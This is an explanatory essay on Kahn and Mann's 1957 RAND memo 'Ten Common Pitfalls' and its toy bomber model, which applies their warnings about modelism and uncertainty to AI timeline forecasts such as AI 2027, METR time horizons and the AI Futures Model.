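# Kahn and Mann's "Ten Common Pitfalls" and quantitative models of AI risk

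## The 1957 memo and the kind of analysis it criticised

"Ten Common Pitfalls" catalogues errors in military systems analysis, the quantitative study of what weapons and forces to build for a future war. Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann wrote it at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force, and RAND issued it in 1957 as research memorandum RM-1937. Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and wrote some of the best-known books on nuclear strategy. He and Mann were writing for people who planned bomber forces. These planners had to give advice about a future that nobody could observe, and to do it with numbers they had to build a model and reason from it. People who now forecast when AI will reach some capability, or estimate the chance that it causes a catastrophe, are in much the same position.

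### Operations research and systems analysis

Systems analysis grew out of a narrower practice called operations research. During the Second World War, the armed forces put scientists to work on how best to use the equipment they already had, including how many ships should sail in a convoy, how far apart the ships should be, and from what altitude aircraft should bomb. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a companion to the pitfalls memo, call the wartime analyst's problem "conceptually quite simple". The analyst knew the equipment on both sides fairly well and had a definite objective.

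In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, the RAND economist Charles Hitch (1955) describes a typical case, in which analysts had to choose a formation for bombers attacking targets deep in Germany. The aircraft were B-17s, and their number, their bombs, the targets and the German defences were all fixed. The best formation was obviously the one that would lose the fewest aircraft for a given amount of destruction.

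The analysts often did well at this, and their advice could differ sharply from existing practice and still be demonstrably better. Kahn and Mann attribute this success to the newness of the equipment. Borrowing a comparison from the strategist Bernard Brodie, they note that Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar was forty years old and still a match for most of the ships in the battle. An admiral of that time could spend his life perfecting his art without fearing that its basic conditions would change, and a visiting mathematician would have had little to teach him. In the 1940s nobody had such experience with the new weapons, so almost any honest and technically competent person could find something useful to say.

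After the war, RAND and others applied the same methods to deciding what to build. Kahn and Mann say that systems analysis relates to operations research roughly as strategy relates to tactics. The systems analyst designs a force for contingencies five, ten or even fifteen years away, without definite equipment and sometimes without a definite objective. The analyst therefore also has to decide what conditions the force will meet and what the country will want it to do. Kahn and Mann write that "competent, honest people often don't do very well" at this work, which also requires "a certain sophistication".

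Hitch used arithmetic to show how much harder the problem becomes. Suppose an analysis of a new bomber's development considers only ten variables: the aircraft's speed, range and altitude, its formation and flight path, the number and general location of its bases, its targets, its bombs, and the enemy's defences. If each can take only two values, there are 2^10, or 1,024, combinations to compare. With four values each, there are 4^10, or more than a million. The wartime formation problem, simplified to the same degree, had two, four or at most sixteen combinations.

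Faster computers are of limited help, because somebody still has to find data for every combination. So the analyst decides in advance, mostly by judgment, which variables matter, and drops the rest or lumps them together. Hitch thought that most failed systems analyses went wrong at this step. Some included a mass of useless calculation, and others left out a factor on which the whole decision depended. A careful analyst can do every later calculation correctly and never find the mistake, which largely explains why honesty and competence were not enough.

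### Three grades of conclusion

If an analysis rests so heavily on judgment, its readers need to know how much of it they are asked to take on trust. Kahn and Mann sort conclusions into three grades.

An *intuitive judgment* comes from a person's experience and background, and is about as good as the person who makes it. Nobody else can see how that person reached it. Most decisions in business and government are intuitive judgments.

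A *considered opinion* has its logic laid out, usually in numbers. At best it follows from an impartial look at the known facts, with explicit allowance for uncertainty. At worst it is what Kahn and Mann call a "misleading rationalization of a prejudged position". Its value still depends on its author, but readers who can follow the logic have some chance of forming a considered opinion of their own.

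A *scientific or technical "fact"* (the quotation marks are theirs) no longer depends on any particular person, because others have repeated the experiment or calculation and got the same answer.

Kahn and Mann illustrate the difference between considered opinion and intuitive judgment with a general who wants to drop more bombs on the enemy in the next 30 days. An analyst gathers technical facts about pilots, aircraft and enemy defences, studies various tactics, and reports two options. The general can double the number of bombs on target, give or take 20%, and lose three times as many aircraft, also within 20%. Or he can triple the bombs, within 20%, and lose ten times as many aircraft, within 30%. On the central figures, losses per bomb delivered rise by half under the first plan and more than triple under the second. The analyst's report is a considered opinion. The general picks the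 second plan because the bombs matter so much to him that he will accept the loss of most of his air force. He could have chosen the first plan on the same information, so his choice is an intuitive judgment.

Kahn and Mann do not blame the general for this or suggest that he had a better way to choose, but they hold the analyst to a stricter standard. A report that offered "a fair number more bombs" for "many planes" would have been almost useless to the general, since he could not have weighed one against the other. They also want analysts to label a conclusion "conjecture" when they have no explicit argument for it. They grant that some colleagues will disagree. Their reason is partly that an analyst who keeps offering intuitive judgments gets drawn into daily policy fights and becomes a partisan.

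Systems analysts mostly deal in considered opinions, with some technical facts mixed in. Good and bad analyses look alike on paper, since both have charts and equations. They usually differ in the model, by which Kahn and Mann mean, broadly, the assumptions of the study. They complain of military staff papers that open with a list of assumptions, many of them irrelevant, but omit the ones that determined the result. A mathematician will generally be better at stating assumptions and working out what follows from them. This does not mean that the assumptions are any more realistic, "only that his mistakes will be more evident", which is an advantage only to readers who look for them.

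### How the memo came about

Kahn and Mann were teaching such readers. Edward Quade directed a one-week RAND course for Air Force audiences, "An Appreciation of Systems Analysis", intended mainly to make them more critical consumers of analyses. *Techniques of Systems Analysis* is a nearly verbatim version of a lecture and workshop that filled one afternoon of the course. Kahn and Mann meant it as the first part of a book, *Military Planning in an Uncertain World*. The second part would cover the techniques of operations research, and the third, on philosophy and method, would open with "Ten Common Pitfalls" as chapter 12. In June 1957 the book was still a plan, though RAND had already issued the pitfalls chapter and three others as separate papers.

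In the foreword to the companion memorandum, Kahn and Mann also explain how the pitfalls chapter began. They had prepared it as "a diatribe against certain common practices", and they admit that the original was "somewhat immodest and immoderate". They softened it and removed every classified or personal example, which they complain left it with a "slightly saccharine flavor which we deplore but cannot avoid". The cuts probably also made the chapter less instructive. Elsewhere in the same memorandum, they remark that showing what sophistication means would require discussing real mistakes, and that these tend to stay classified.

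Two colleagues, Albert Wohlstetter and Andrew Marshall, contributed much to the ideas. Kahn and Mann describe them as co-authors of the chapter "in a creative sense", free to disown particular paragraphs. Both men lectured on the RAND course on subjects close to the memo's concerns, Wohlstetter on "Behind the Models Behind the Briefings" and Marshall on "The Treatment of Uncertainty".

A third colleague, Harvey Lynn, wrote a satire on the pitfalls called "Nine Helpful Hints". The journal of the Operations Research Society of America published it in August 1956, so some version of the pitfalls was circulating at least ten months before the foreword. Kahn and Mann revised the satire and included it as chapter 13, with a warning not to blame Lynn for any particular remark.

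The foreword does not list the ten pitfalls, and this account of Kahn and Mann's views rests on the companion memorandum, not on the text of RM-1937. Kahn also produced a different list of ten with Anthony Wiener, and the two are easy to confuse. Their *Ways To Go Wrong* discusses why social decisions turn out badly, beginning with decision-makers whose criteria are too narrow.

### Earlier doubts and later lists

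RAND analysts were arguing over the foundations of their work by the late 1940s, years before Kahn and Mann's memo. Dodova (2016) found this in archival documents and reports it in *Systémová analýza*, a doctoral thesis on the methodology of the Cold War. In 1954 Armen Alchian and Reuben Kessel wrote a RAND paper titled *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*. In a short passage that Dodova quotes, they observe that the thing to optimise varies with the problem and may be cost, destruction, speed or something else.

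A year later, Hitch put more emphasis on the choice of criterion, which he thought was frequently the central difficulty in designing an analysis. Analysts can't calculate which criterion to prefer when different criteria favour different choices. For example, the best air force for a thermonuclear war is not the best one for small wars, and concentrating on missiles might be just right for 1966 but leave the country weaker in 1960.

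Hitch also warned against ignoring uncertainty. Suppose a plan depends on ten doubtful factors, such as whether overseas bases will be available, and the analyst makes a best guess about each. If every guess has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A study based only on the best guesses would ignore possible futures with a combined probability of more than 99%. This calculation assumes that the guesses are independent. If they tended to be right or wrong together, the odds would be better, though never above 60%. Hitch listed attrition rates, the enemy's reactions, the political situation, new technology and chance as sources of uncertainty. He considered chance "the least of our worries", because doubts about the other four usually outweighed it, and he expected elaborate methods for handling it to be "an expensive frill" in long-range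 problems.

In *Pitfalls of Analysis and the Analysis of Pitfalls*, the statistician Giandomenico Majone (1977) counts a 1957 work by Kahn and Mann, probably the pitfalls memo, among the "minor classics" of this literature. He defines a pitfall as a conceptual error that people fall into often and easily because it looks plausible. Unlike a blunder, such as a wrong number in a table, a pitfall ruins the argument from the evidence to the conclusion.

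One of Majone's examples comes from B. O. Koopman, who in 1956 mocked the "fabulous law of averages". The supposed law is E[f(X)] = f(E[X]), where X is an uncertain quantity, f(X) is the result that depends on it, and E stands for the average. An analyst who relies on it calculates f for the average value of X and treats the answer as the average result. Suppose a raid succeeds if at least ten aircraft arrive and fails otherwise, and either none or twenty will arrive, with equal odds. On average ten arrive, so the model predicts certain success, although the true chance is one half. The shortcut is harmless when f is close to a straight line over the range that matters, because the two sides of the equation are then nearly equal. For Majone, the error is using a method without asking whether it works in the case at hand.

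Majone also offered an explanation for why systems analysts wrote so much about pitfalls and most natural scientists so little. Systems analysts could seldom verify a recommendation directly, whereas physicists can usually test their conclusions. Physicists also belong to a profession that checks its members' work, while Majone considered quality control in systems analysis still "embryonic" in 1977.

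Quade, who had directed the RAND course, kept returning to the subject. In a two-page RAND paper, *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959), he stressed that the question matters, not the model, and that analysis should create alternatives as well as eliminate them. In *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis* (1966), he distinguished pitfalls in the problem itself, such as its uncertainties, from those the analyst introduces, such as bias. Majone and Quade's book *Pitfalls of Analysis* (1980) collected chapters that grew out of a 1977 workshop at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. In his own chapter, Quade warned against measuring what is easy to measure instead of what is important, and against letting a model replace the decision-maker.

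Majone and Quade wrote that avoiding the pitfalls on such lists secures only a minimum standard of quality. They left out the pitfalls of handling uncertainty, saying that other books treated them well. But Hodges and Pyles (1990), in another RAND report, *Onward Through the Fog*, found that the common style of policy analysis still omitted crucial sources of uncertainty and neglected the ability of systems to respond to the unexpected. They argued that this produced a pervasive and systematic bias.

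## Modelism and uncertainty in Kahn and Mann's bomber example

Kahn and Mann illustrate their warnings with one invented problem, which fills most of *Techniques of Systems Analysis*. They call it a toy and insist that every number in it is hypothetical. In a few places they make an error themselves and admit it a page or two later.

The attackers have a fixed budget and buy planes and bombs at $5 million apiece. Their targets are enemy aircraft on two airfields. They must first pass an area defence, whose forces the enemy can move to wherever a threat appears, and then a local defence around each field. Each plane carries one bomb or none, and those without bombs fly as escorts to confuse and overload the defenders.

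Overloading works because the defenders have a limited number of fighters. Suppose F fighters each pick one of B planes at random and shoot it down. A given plane escapes any one fighter with probability 1 − 1/B and all of them with probability (1 − 1/B)^F, or roughly e^(−F/B). With F = 8, this approximation gives each plane about a 0.37 chance of surviving in a raid of eight and 0.61 in a raid of sixteen, close to the curve that Kahn and Mann use for the area defence. Bombs have diminishing returns, since the first one on a field destroys 40% of the aircraft there and the second destroys 40% of the remainder, for a total of 64%.

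Once past the area defence, the commander can send every surviving plane to one field or half to each. A concentrated force loses a smaller share of its planes to the local defence, but it leaves half the enemy's aircraft untouched. Concentrating does better on a budget of $100 million, but splitting does better at $150 million. The mix of planes and bombs matters much less. At $100 million the best mix is about 12 planes and 8 bombs, and any mix from 14 planes and 6 bombs to 10 of each does nearly as well.

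These results come from an expected-value model, which replaces chance events with their averages. If 12 planes each have a 0.51 chance of passing the area defence, the analyst calculates as if six always pass, though exactly six would get through in fewer than a quarter of raids.

### Regrouping in a space that does not exist

The commander might do better to postpone the choice between one field and two. He could wait until the planes had passed the area defence, count the survivors, and split the force if many had survived or concentrate it if few had. He could also rebalance a group that had, for example, lost all its bombers and had only escorts left. In Kahn and Mann's chart, this "deferred decision" beats the ordinary plan at all but the smallest budgets.

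Kahn and Mann then took this back, because they had ignored the difficulty of regrouping over enemy territory, which was probably great enough to make the manoeuvre not worth trying. They had also "pushed our model much too far". The calculation treats the area defence as a thin barrier, with time and space behind it in which to regroup. Real area and local defences both occupy a good deal of space, and no neutral zone lies between them. Planes that delayed the decision until they were deep inside would fly roundabout routes, spend longer in the area defence and suffer heavier losses. Kahn and Mann also admitted that they had exaggerated the gain on their chart because the calculated gain was too small to see.

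Kahn and Mann call this error modelism. The thin-barrier assumption was adequate for the original problem, where the planes flew straight to their targets and only the odds of getting through counted, but it became misleading once the question was what the planes could do between the barriers. They conclude that a model can be quite satisfactory for one kind of question and misleading for another. The arithmetic was right, so finding the mistake required knowing what a real air defence looks like.

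Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, a lecture from the same RAND course, thought that analysts tended to neglect this kind of knowledge because they spent most of their time manipulating models. In his view, asking fruitful questions, inventing good alternatives and interpreting the results mattered far more, and he compared skill with models to a novelist's good handwriting. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, considered the main combat models almost entirely unvalidated and thought most of them could not be adequately validated, but he still found six legitimate uses for such models.

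### Chance variation and model uncertainty

To bring chance back into the problem, Kahn and Mann use a Monte Carlo calculation, which estimates probabilities by running a model many times with random numbers. They compare it to estimating the odds of winning at solitaire. Counting every winning shuffle could take more than a lifetime, but anybody can play a thousand games and see how many they win.

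Their class ran the calculation by hand for 12 planes, eight of them carrying bombs, all sent to one field. The first random number, 0.10, was low, so only two of the eight bombers passed the area defence. The next was 0.33, and two of the four escorts passed. The third was 0.77, and one of the two bombers survived the local defence. Its bomb destroyed 40% of one field, or 20% of the enemy's aircraft. Three more trials gave 20%, 32% and 20%.

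The average of the four trials is 0.23, and a complete calculation gives 0.29. Kahn and Mann put the probable error of four trials at 0.05, which means the estimate has an even chance of being off by more than 0.05. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so 400 trials would reduce it to about 0.005.

The expected-value model had given 0.34 for the same force, which was too high because good luck adds less than bad luck takes away where returns diminish. Koopman's joke about the law of averages relies on the same effect. To a first approximation, the true average differs from the expected-value answer by ½g″σ², where g is the damage done by a given number of planes, g″ measures how sharply that curve bends at the average, and σ² is the variance in the number of planes that get through. At small budgets the curve bends the other way, so the model underestimates the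 damage.

Kahn and Mann did not think this error was always worth correcting. An allocation that looks good in the expected-value model also looks good in the full model, and the expected-value model takes about a tenth of the work. They also say that the inaccuracy of the underlying model "probably swamps it". They are discussing the expected-value shortcut, but the same reasoning applies to the difference between running four trials and running four thousand.

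Once the analyst assumes that each plane has a 0.51 chance of getting through, the only uncertainty left is what Kahn and Mann call Statistical Uncertainty, the kind found in honest gambling. This is the chance variation in a model's outcomes when its assumptions are taken as true. But the analyst reads the 0.51 off a curve, and Kahn and Mann remark that a sound curve requires "the right kind of crystal ball". If the enemy had the equivalent of 12 fighters instead of eight, the formula would give each plane a chance of about 0.37, and between four and five of the 12 planes would get through on average. The analyst could not detect this error by running trials at 0.51, even a million of them.

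Model uncertainty is doubt about whether a model's form and assumptions fit the world. Kahn and Mann place it in a wider category, Real Uncertainty, which also includes disagreement about aims. People may attach probabilities to a war or a technological breakthrough, but they are unlikely to agree on the numbers. A single person can perhaps treat such probabilities like the odds in a game, but a group can usually do no better than set limits within which most reasonable people would place the probability.

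### Two objectives and no formula for choosing

Kahn and Mann had one war in mind, in which the first blow might be decisive, so they set two thresholds for destruction instead of using the average. The average would be a sensible measure for a country that expected to fight a long series of wars. Destroying 30% of the enemy's aircraft would deny him a satisfactory victory, and the prospect of that might deter him from starting a war. Destroying 60% would leave him too weak to get much past the attackers' own defences, which Kahn and Mann count as winning.

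With 14 planes and 6 bombs, a concentrated attack has a 0.648 chance of destroying at least 30% of the enemy's aircraft. It has no chance of destroying 60%, because half the aircraft are on the other field. Splitting the force lowers the chance of destroying at least 30% to 0.388 but gives a 0.019 chance of destroying 60%. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. One bomb on one field and three on the other destroy 59%, which Kahn and Mann count as falling short, though they admit that doing so is unrealistic. By their figures, counting it as a success would raise the chance of winning from about 2% to just over 3%.

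Kahn and Mann can calculate all these probabilities, but they consider the choice between the objectives a matter of taste that reflects a country's values. They were willing to bet that any analysis of that choice would contain "very few multiplications". The choice matters most for middling budgets, between about $75 million and $125 million, because a very rich attacker who aims at 60% is likely to reach 30% anyway, and a very poor one has almost no chance of reaching 60%.

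Averages can also hide a weak force's deterrent value. A $60 million force destroys about a twentieth of the target on average, which would "scarcely even annoy the enemy". But it has a better than one in ten chance of destroying 30%, which might be enough to make an enemy hesitate. Kahn and Mann caution that specific probabilities like these would be misleading in most realistic analyses, and that analysts often speak only of low, medium or high confidence.

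### Designing for contingencies

Running a model more carefully does little about Real Uncertainty, so in chapter 3 Kahn and Mann change the task. The analyst stops looking for the best force in one expected war and looks for a force that performs acceptably in many possible ones. They call this contingency design, and list six things that it should allow for:

- the size and type of the enemy's attack
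- degradation of one's own performance
- variation in the enemy's performance
- chance factors, such as the weather
- strategic and political changes, such as the loss of foreign bases
- technological progress

Kahn and Mann use the word "degradation" for their own side because planners tend to be too optimistic about their own forces and new equipment. Estimates of the enemy can be too low or too high. Some people had dismissed the Japanese as unable to aim. Others credited an enemy with spending most of his national product on aircraft, while in separate studies he was credited with spending the same money on atomic energy or air defence.

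Kahn and Mann conclude that engineers in fast-moving fields overestimate what they can do soon and underestimate long-term progress. Between 1945 and 1947, many competent engineers promised wonderful electronic computers within a year or two. By 1949 they had built only modest ones, and some joked that the computer was always 18 months away. By 1951 almost all the better machines were working well, and by 1956 computers were outperforming even the wilder extrapolations of 1946. Kahn and Mann support their conclusion with anecdotes, not a systematic count of forecasts.

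The B-36 bomber shows how much circumstances could change during one project. According to Albert Wohlstetter, the Air Force conceived it in April 1941 as insurance against the loss of Britain. By the summer of 1943 Britain was safe, and the B-36 had become insurance against failure in the Pacific. Kahn and Mann say that none of the analyses behind its design considered that it might carry atomic bombs, face jet fighters or be used against Russia. Any one of these changes could have destroyed or enormously increased its value.

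In the toy problem, contingency design means dividing $150 million among area defences, local defences and airfield shelters to protect one's own aircraft. The best plan against a small attack puts $72 million into area defences, while the best plan against a large attack spends everything on shelters. Kahn and Mann also tried a compromise, with $30 million each for area and local defences and $90 million for shelters. The table gives the share of aircraft that survive.

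| Defence designed for | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack | 70% | 39% | 16% |
| Medium attack | 68% | 40% | 20% |
| Large attack | 51% | 31% | 26% |
| All three (compromise) | 66% | 38% | 24% |

The compromise is never the best choice, but a specialised design would do only 4% to 12% better against the attack it was designed for. Kahn and Mann looked for a defence at least 95% as effective as the best one against each of the three attacks, but could not find one. They lowered the standard to 90% for the large attack, and acknowledged that deciding where to lower it was an intuitive judgment.

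All three attacks, however, follow the rules of the model. Kahn and Mann next gave the enemy a missile that planes could launch from beyond the reach of the local defences, so the money spent on those defences was wasted. Survival under the small attack fell from about two-thirds to 48%, and under the large one from 24% to 16%. They expected readers to object that they had promised to stick to a definite model, and replied that the enemy had made no such promise. A design can hold up across a wide range of inputs and still fail because the model leaves something out.

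### Arguing from the opponent's assumptions

When people dispute the inputs, Kahn and Mann also recommend an a fortiori comparison, in which the analyst deliberately overestimates the costs and difficulties of the preferred option and checks whether it still wins. If it does, nobody has to settle the true costs. The regrouping plan had been treated the opposite way, since its extra difficulties were counted as zero.

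Kahn and Mann illustrate the method with a country that already has $30 million each in area defences, local defences and shelters, and another $60 million to spend. The analyst wants more shelters. One rival would spend the $60 million entirely on local defences, and another entirely on area defences. Each rival thinks their favoured defence is 10% more effective than the analyst estimates, and shelters 10% less effective. The analyst therefore redoes the comparison with the rivals' figures.

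Local defences now do worse than shelters under all three attacks. Area defences do slightly better than shelters under the small attack, with 70% of aircraft surviving against 65%, but much worse under the large attack, with 7% against 21%. The analyst only has to persuade an advocate of area defences that it would be unwise to rely on a large attack not happening, not that one is likely.

If the preferred option cannot outperform the alternatives under assumptions that favour them, the analyst can do a break-even analysis, which finds the assumptions under which two options perform equally well and asks people whether those assumptions look too optimistic or too pessimistic. Kahn and Mann thought that skill in these two methods, more than anything else, separated professionals from amateurs. Both methods still depend on the model, though, and changing the effectiveness of each defence by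 10% would not have revealed the missile.

### Kahn's defence of numbers

Kahn still defended the use of numbers in the preface to *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). John Wohlstetter (2010) quotes this defence in *Herman Kahn*, a selection from Kahn's writings on nuclear strategy. Kahn grants that people are right to be suspicious of calculations, but denies that analyses without numbers are any less misleading. He also thought people needed quantities to communicate "even intuitive notions with any accuracy".

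Kahn conceded that figures might give "an appearance of great certainty", and said that he had been careful to use words such as "about" and "may". That is a weak safeguard, since readers can easily remember a number and forget the "about" in front of it. But later in the book he also wrote that even with tested missiles, nobody could accurately calculate the upper and lower limits of an attack's results, and he criticised laymen and "narrow professionals" for treating the matter as a simple problem in engineering and physics. He wanted analysts to keep using numbers and to say how rough they were.

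## Forecasts of when AI capabilities will arrive

Writers on AI risk do not seem to cite "Ten Common Pitfalls". Searches of the web and arXiv (an online archive of research papers) for the memo's title, RAND number and authors' names found no such citation. The closest result was *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008), which covers RAND's systems analysis as history. A citation may exist, but for now any comparison between Kahn and Mann's warnings and AI forecasting is an inference.

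Timeline models, which forecast when AI will reach a given capability, are a natural place to look for modelism. Critics say that the shape a modeller picks for the growth curve largely determines the forecast date, whatever the data. If the critics are right, these forecasts are a fairly pure case of modelism.

### The AI 2027 model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecast's median can be later than its most likely year if the distribution has a long tail of later dates.

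The story drew on a timeline model that forecast when AI could replace the best human programmers at an AI company. One of the model's methods used time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The modellers chose the time horizon an AI would need to count as a superhuman coder and a rule for how fast horizons double, then calculated when AI would reach it. They repeated this many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, a Monte Carlo calculation like the one Kahn and Mann's class did by hand.

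Most of the problems came from the assumption about how long each doubling of the horizon takes. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. The modellers also gave substantial weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because later doublings may require less new skill than early ones. Somebody who can run a one-year project, for example, can probably run a two-year project too. An AI that matched people at everything would also have no finite horizon.

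titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, criticized the model in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal considered the arguments for the faster curve conceptually flawed and objected that its forecasts hardly depended on the starting data. Even the "exponential" option was not exponential, because the code also let AI speed up research along the way.

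### How the curve affects the date

A simple calculation, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, makes the complaint about starting data easy to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. A target of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, is log₂(2,000/27), or about 6.2, doublings away. At a constant 3.6 months each, those doublings would take about 22 months.

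If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first takes 3.6 months, the second 3.24, and so on. Then n doublings take 36 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, or about 17 months here. As n grows, the total approaches a limit of 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in three years regardless of its starting length. The table shows how long it takes to reach a 2,000-hour horizon from other starting points.

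| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 22 months | 17 months |
| 1 hour | 39 months | 25 months |
| 1 minute | 61 months | 30 months |
| 1 second | 82 months | 33 months |

On this curve, an AI that could barely manage one-second tasks today would still be able to do year-long tasks in under three years, so titotal was right that the starting data matter little. The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If each took 5% less, the horizon would become infinite after 72 months, and if each took 20% less, it would do so after 18 months.

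The data will probably not show which curve is right in time to be useful, because the curves in the example are only about 11 days apart after two doublings. They are five months apart at 2,000 hours and almost 20 months apart at 200,000 hours (about a century of work). The choice of curve therefore matters little when forecasting nearby targets, but it matters a lot when forecasting superintelligence.

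The example also combines a starting point of 27 hours with a doubling time that may describe a different trend. The 27 hours comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time may be based on a different mix of tasks.

Past doubling times give the faster curve some support. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. But a one-off change in training methods could also explain the shorter doubling times. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, favoured that explanation and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. It put growth at ten times a year, which is also a doubling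 every 3.6 months. METR's November figure matched that rate, so the slowdown had not yet begun.

### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon is itself the output of a statistical model. METR gives each task a length t, the time a skilled person needs for it, and assumes that an AI model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the AI model's results.

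METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an example in which better performance would have lowered a model's score, purely because of the formula. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, although it had failed some tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. If it had passed all of those tasks, the estimate would have fallen to 9 hours. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% success at a longer task length.

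The choice of tasks matters more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, and METR found that the mix of tasks often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts a forecast by 3.6 months. This kind of measurement error affects a forecast less than uncertainty about the target does.

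The target horizon is also largely a guess. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that Kokotajlo had lowered the 80%-success horizon required for automated coding from three years to one because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, like degrees Celsius, so nobody can say whether capability itself is growing exponentially. If that's right, the dispute over the curve is about hours of human work, and it bears on capability only to the extent that those hours track capability.

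### The reply and the new model

Eli Lifland, who worked on the AI 2027 model, replied that it was imperfect but the "least bad" timeline model available. titotal wanted models to have strong conceptual or empirical support before people acted on them. Lifland asked which timeline model met that standard, and how people should decide if none did. Lifland also defended publishing flawed models, saying that this lets others see where a forecast comes from and criticise it. titotal's critique is decent evidence for this, since it required access to the code.

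Others accepted the criticism without giving up on the model. *The practical value of flawed models* had already run the simulation with the probability of the faster curve set to roughly zero. Anyone who distrusts an assumption in published code can change it in the same way, which is hardly possible with a forecaster's private hunch. Hodges's list of uses for bad models offers similar support. It includes prompting people to think and making a fortiori arguments, neither of which requires the model to be accurate.

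Lifland released an updated version in June 2025, which titotal thought addressed some of the objections but not most of them. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, then built a successor called the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is an automated coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model ties progress to "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software, and accounts for AI speeding up AI research. At first, though, it still used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require.

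By August 2026 the modellers themselves wrote in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method had "huge weaknesses". They could not say which horizon, if any, corresponded to an automated coder, and people disagreed strongly about how far the trend would accelerate. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers.

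The simplest uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as something like a lower bound, it would take 44 months. The model's forecast therefore depends on its starting data, which answers titotal's complaint but makes the poor quality of the data matter more. Some of the data came from surveys of Anthropic employees, who Kokotajlo thought probably overestimated their speed-up.

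Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date and took this as some reason for confidence. The agreement is only a weak reason, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the modellers may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views. Under Kahn and Mann's grading, the shared date counts as a considered opinion rather than a technical fact.

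The modellers allowed for errors they could not identify. Brendan Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. For the same reason, Lifland had earlier moved his median for a superhuman coder to 2030, from the AI 2027 model's December 2028, and in August he thought the later date looked better. However, both adjustments only made the forecasts later.

### The November surprise

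Three months later, new evidence moved their forecasts in the other direction. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

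They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace all of a company's human researchers, to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

To update the forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate. The median date among these was February 2027. This procedure assumes that the model's form is sound and that events happened to follow one of its rarer runs. But an outcome to which the model gave such a low probability is also a reason to doubt the model. They recognised this and looked for why the model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

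The evidence for the surprise is hard to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. It may be reasonable to shift a forecast by a year or more because of one such estimate, but outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust.

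### A six-week delay

In late November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland added that the modellers thought this estimate slightly too low.

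Kahn and Mann's regrouping plan failed because they applied their model to a nonexistent space between defences. The AI Futures Project took more care, having rebuilt its model in August to simulate the leading company's training run, partly to study policies of this kind. The result also has a sensible explanation, since research at Anthropic continues during the delay.

The estimate's precision may be justified even though the forecasts had just moved by a year or more. The estimate is the difference between two versions of the same future, with and without the delay, and many errors affect both equally. Errors in the link between pretraining and research speed don't cancel, however, and a small one could easily change the estimate from three days to ten.

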